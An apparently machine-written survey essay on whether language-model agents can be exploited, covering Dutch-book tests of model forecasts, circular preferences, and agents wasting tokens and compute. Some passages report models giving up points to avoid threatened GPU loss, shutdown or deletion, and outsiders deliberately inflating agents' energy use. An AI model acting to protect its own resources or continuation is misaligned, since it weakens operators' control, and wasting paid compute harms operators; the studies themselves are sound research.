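The observer often doesn't need the exact weights. Suppose an agent can store a resource for free, has plenty of room for it and is never worse off for having it, as is nearly true of prepaid credit with no expiry date. The observer can then keep a running total of the agent's gains and losses from trading. If the total never rises above zero, the trades can't have helped, because the agent could have done everything it did without them by keeping the extra credit until it needed it.

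Suppose an agent gives up 2 GPU-hours on Monday and gets 1 back on Tuesday and 1 on Wednesday. Its running total is −2, then −1, then 0. It has broken even at best, and it has lost if it could have used the returned hours sooner. If it instead gets 2 GPU-hours on Monday and gives back 3 on Wednesday, the total is +2 and then −1. This could be a sensible loan, but we can't tell without knowing how urgently the agent needed compute on Monday. The rule doesn't work for the agent that trades electricity between night and day without a battery, because that agent can't store unused electricity.

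When the resource can't be stored, a rough range for what a unit is worth may be enough to identify a loss, as it was for trades between GPU-hours and kilowatt-hours. If a kilowatt-hour by day is worth at most three times as much as one at night, then giving up 4 at night for 1 by day is a loss, while giving up 2 for 1 may or may not be.

Even if the observer knows that the agent can't have gained, they can conclude that it has lost only if they also know that it would have used the missing amount. A queue of jobs long enough to use up all the agent's credit is good evidence of this, even if the observer doesn't know what the jobs are for. If the observer knows that the agent has only one job, and that the job takes 10 GPU-hours, they can dismiss the first 90 rounds.

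An observer needs a different kind of knowledge to avoid missing losses, because they have to know what to count. It helps to know what an agent makes or protects, even without knowing how it values one amount against another. Someone who knows only that an agent wants paperclips can see that it lost something if it ended with the same compute and one paperclip fewer. To judge a sale of 10 paperclips for 3 GPU-hours, they would also need to know how many paperclips a GPU-hour can make.

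## What has been measured in language-model agents, and whose loss it is

For most AI agents now in use, an observer can read the task somebody gave them but can't tell whether they want anything for themselves. These agents run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions or, when connected to other software, take actions such as editing files. Researchers have tested how consistent the models' beliefs and preferences are, mostly using imaginary money. They have separately measured the models' waste of compute and energy, real resources that belong to somebody else.

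### Bets that nobody placed

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models to forecast stock returns and calculated how much a bettor could win for certain from the answers. Each model saw a stock's returns for the previous 60 trading days and gave probabilities for the next day's return. The researchers measured returns in standard deviations, so that 1 is a fairly typical daily move for that stock, and divided the scale into four ranges at −1, 0 and 1. Combining the ranges gives 14 events to ask about. Each question went to a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

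In one case, three of a model's answers didn't add up:

- The return will be between −1 and 0: 0.4000.
- The return will be between 0 and 1: 0.3833.
- The return will be between −1 and 1: 0.8167.

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a bet on each narrow range from the model and sell the model a bet on the wide range, with each bet paying a third of a unit if it wins. At the model's prices, the bettor pays (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 and receives 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one narrow bet and pays out a third on the wide one. If it falls outside, no bet pays out. The bettor keeps 0.0111 either way.

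To find the best set of bets against all 14 answers, Andrews and Sarkar solve

largest guaranteed profit = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The condition limits the total stake to one unit.

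The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A model that gave a 70% probability to an event and 70% to its opposite would allow a profit of 0.20, and one that gave 50.2% to both would allow 0.002. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

Nobody placed these bets, and the models had no money to lose. Andrews and Sarkar treat the profit as a measure of inconsistency, and they warn that a model's answers may not correspond to anything it believes. The result depends heavily on how they asked the questions. When they put all 14 in one query, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared, but mentioning that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning significantly increased it. Little of this is due to chance, because 95% of the model's answers were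 identical in all five repetitions.

Who could lose depends partly on whether the estimates came from separate sessions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate chats, gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that somebody else would. Suppose two copies of the model each place a bet with a company's money. One pays $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if a Democrat wins, and the other pays $0.55 for a bet that returns $1 if somebody else does. Each bet is fair by the estimate of the copy that bought it, and neither copy knows about the other. The company loses $0.05 whoever wins, because it pays $1.05 for the two bets and gets back $1.

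### Preferences that don't fit together

Models can also give inconsistent answers about what things are worth. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) told six models what a user wanted and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. They asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. They also presented two offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change for the user to like both equally.

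If the user would pay $400 for one room and $360 for another, and both cost $300, then when asked to compare them, the model should say the second room needs a $40 discount to match the first. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. No set of dollar values fitted these averages for any of the six models. Even the best-fitting values missed the answers by about 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers in 1 to 6 of the 48 comparisons for each model.

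A seller might be able to exploit such a reversal. Suppose a booking agent has reserved one of two rooms for a user. It values the rooms separately, concludes that the other room is worth $40 more to the user, and pays up to $40 to switch. Later it compares the rooms directly, concludes that the original is worth $20 more, and pays up to $20 to switch back. The user then has the original room and up to $60 less. Ford and colleagues didn't offer the models any trades. The models were also estimating the user's preferences, so their answers don't show what the models themselves might want.

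*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether inconsistent choices by seven models could be random noise around a stable ranking. The questions included which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Suppose a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. If a single ranking with independent noise produces these choices, the model should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the wording of the question and the order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS-20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

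Their explanation is that a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose it is equally likely to use A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B. It will then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. For the runaway-car questions, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B, while describing DeepSeek-R1 14B took nearly five.

Whether a seller could exploit such a model depends on how often its ranking changes. If it picks a new ranking for every offer, a seller can charge a penny per swap, repeat any offer it refuses, and keep it trading in a circle. If it keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, it will stop after at most two swaps, at the option it ranks highest. Choices between separate pairs don't show which of these happens. Chawla and colleagues also found circles in answers about city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, where a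 circle shows confusion about facts rather than a preference.

Other tests have found models more consistent. Andrews describes work by Chen and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. It averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on Afriat's index, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. However, tests with only two goods and few budgets give a model little opportunity to contradict itself. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 mostly avoided circular choices, and that only versions trained to chat or follow instructions made any.

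Circular choices may also become rarer as models improve. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. More capable models made fewer circular choices (correlation −0.67). The evidence was weaker for choices between professional tasks. Once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured an option because it was listed first or second, the remaining trend could easily have been due to chance.

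The most direct evidence about money pumps seems to be a 2025 chapter by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper. According to Andrews, they observed that a trader can exploit language models' inconsistent probabilities with Dutch books and their circular preferences with money pumps. Money pumps are therefore more than a theoretical possibility, but we can't call the result a loss for the model without knowing that it valued what it gave up.

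### Compute and energy spent for nothing

An advantage of measuring compute is that the agent really uses it up. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, often a short word or part of a longer one. Providers usually charge by the token, and processing each one takes computing time and energy.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents that write software were most accurate at intermediate levels of token use and less accurate in the runs that used the most tokens. Those runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, which suggests that much of the extra token use achieved little. The repetition may not have caused the failures, though, since an agent that can't solve a problem will also tend to keep looking at the same files.

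*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) identifies waste more directly, counting text as waste if removing it would leave all the useful work in place. It reports four common patterns: restating, duplicate fetching, padding and detours. An agent might repeat a policy already in its instructions, or look up the same entry again in a database that hasn't changed. The paper's example of padding is a long expression of sympathy that does nothing to resolve a customer's request. An upset customer may want the sympathy, however, so what counts as waste depends heavily on the goal.

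Operators can often choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher effort cost substantially more on tasks that the models solved at every setting. We know only in hindsight that lower effort would have been enough, and the operator chose the setting, so the agent isn't wholly responsible for the extra cost. More reasoning may also bring benefits that a count of solved tasks doesn't measure. Andrews cites a finding by Tak and colleagues (2026) that models using more tokens to reason broke the axioms of expected utility less often.

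Tokens also vary greatly in how much they help. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) compares ways of helping stuck coding agents. On tasks involving a single function, 1,000 tokens of added information improved the results at least four times as much as 1,000 tokens of added computation, and in some cases more than twenty times as much. A token count can therefore measure what a run cost the person paying for it, but it is a much poorer measure of how far the waste set back the task.

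Outsiders can also cause waste deliberately. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured increases in energy use of up to 561 times, although the agents still completed most of their tasks. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this waste harms the users or the companies running the agents, even when the agent finishes the job.

### Whether models give weight to their own compute

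These losses would matter to the model itself if it preferred to keep its compute. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for such a preference with a game. The model was told to get as many points as possible, and it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. But the prompt warned that choosing 3 would reduce the model's GPU capacity by an amount given on a scale from 0 to 10.

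Some models gave up points to avoid the reduction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 3 less than half the time once the threat rose above about 1.4 on the scale. That threshold was 2.3 for GPT-4o and 6.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threat barely changed GPT-5's choices and did not change Claude Opus 4.1's. The researchers also tried threats such as shutdown and deletion, and offers of free time. They found no sign of a trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, and what they considered a coherent preference in only 5.

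A model might avoid losing GPUs only because it expects to need them to score points later. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that it was the final round, but the results didn't fit the explanation neatly. Nobody actually took away any GPUs, and the models answered with a single digit, so they may have been responding to the kind of threat described rather than to any effect they expected on themselves. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

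Wang and colleagues let models choose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. The models then had to do what they chose, so the choice affected how many tokens they used. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same length of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones.

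If saving tokens were all that affected a model's choices, it would choose the shorter version every time, so something else must have affected these choices. The most capable models also used more tool calls when the researchers gave them free time. Saving tokens could still affect a model's choices, as long as the kind of work affected them more. But the experiment gives little reason to count every extra token as a loss to the model.

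Even a consistent preference may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people in different countries, and each model's choices fitted a stable ranking. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece about 77% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

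Promising models money doesn't seem to improve their accuracy. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 models answered 68.1% of questions correctly with no payment offered and 68.6% when the prompt offered 50 cents per correct answer. The models may already have been performing as well as they could, or the offer may not have been credible or useful to them. Either way, we can't assume a model is worse off because its imaginary balance falls.

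In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) placed models in a virtual building where each room held messages on a different theme, and found some agreement between what the models said they liked and where they spent their time. They also tested whether adding costs and rewards changed the models' choices. The agreement was clearer in some models and conditions than in others, and Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether they have measured anything good or bad for the models.

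### The operator, the assigned goal and the model

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a software bug, and the agent reads the same unchanged file 20 times before fixing it. The company pays for the extra tokens. If we count the company as the party that may have been exploited, it has lost something it values through decisions it delegated, and got nothing for it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about financial decisions. Anyone who lets a model allocate money also lets the model's preferences guide those decisions, and they may not be able to see these preferences, which can depend on irrelevant details of how the options are presented.

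We can also judge the agent by the goal the company gave it. If the instruction was only to fix the bug, the repeated reading did no harm by that standard. If the agent had to finish by noon or use no more than a million tokens, the reading mattered only if it made the agent miss the limit. But if the company asked it to keep costs as low as possible, every needless token was a loss.

Judging by the assigned goal means treating that goal as the agent's own. This is reasonable if we want to know how well the agent serves the company, and it lets us apply Omohundro's definition of exploitation. It doesn't show that the model would mind the loss. We would need evidence that the model itself gives weight to the tokens, and so far that evidence is mixed and comes mostly from imaginary threats.

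| Measurement | Who would bear the loss | How it fits the definition of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed betting profits (Andrews and Sarkar) | Whoever paid for the bets | Shows that a loss is possible, but nobody lost anything |
| Contradictory dollar values (Ford and colleagues) | The user | Shows a possible loss for the user if an agent traded on both kinds of answer |
| Circular choices (Chawla and colleagues) | Nobody, because nothing was at stake | Shows inconsistency without a loss |
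| Needless tokens (*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*) | Whoever pays for the tokens | Fits if low cost is part of the agent's goal; otherwise it is waste at the payer's expense |
| Deliberately induced energy use (Zhou and colleagues) | The user or operator | Fits on the same condition, or if the agent runs out of a budget it needs |

Needless repetition by an agent told to save money is the closest match to the circling robot. The agent uses up a real resource, learns nothing new, and does worse at a goal stated in its instructions. The bets and circular choices reveal more about what is wrong with the agent's beliefs or preferences, but they don't involve a resource that the agent had and could have used for something else.
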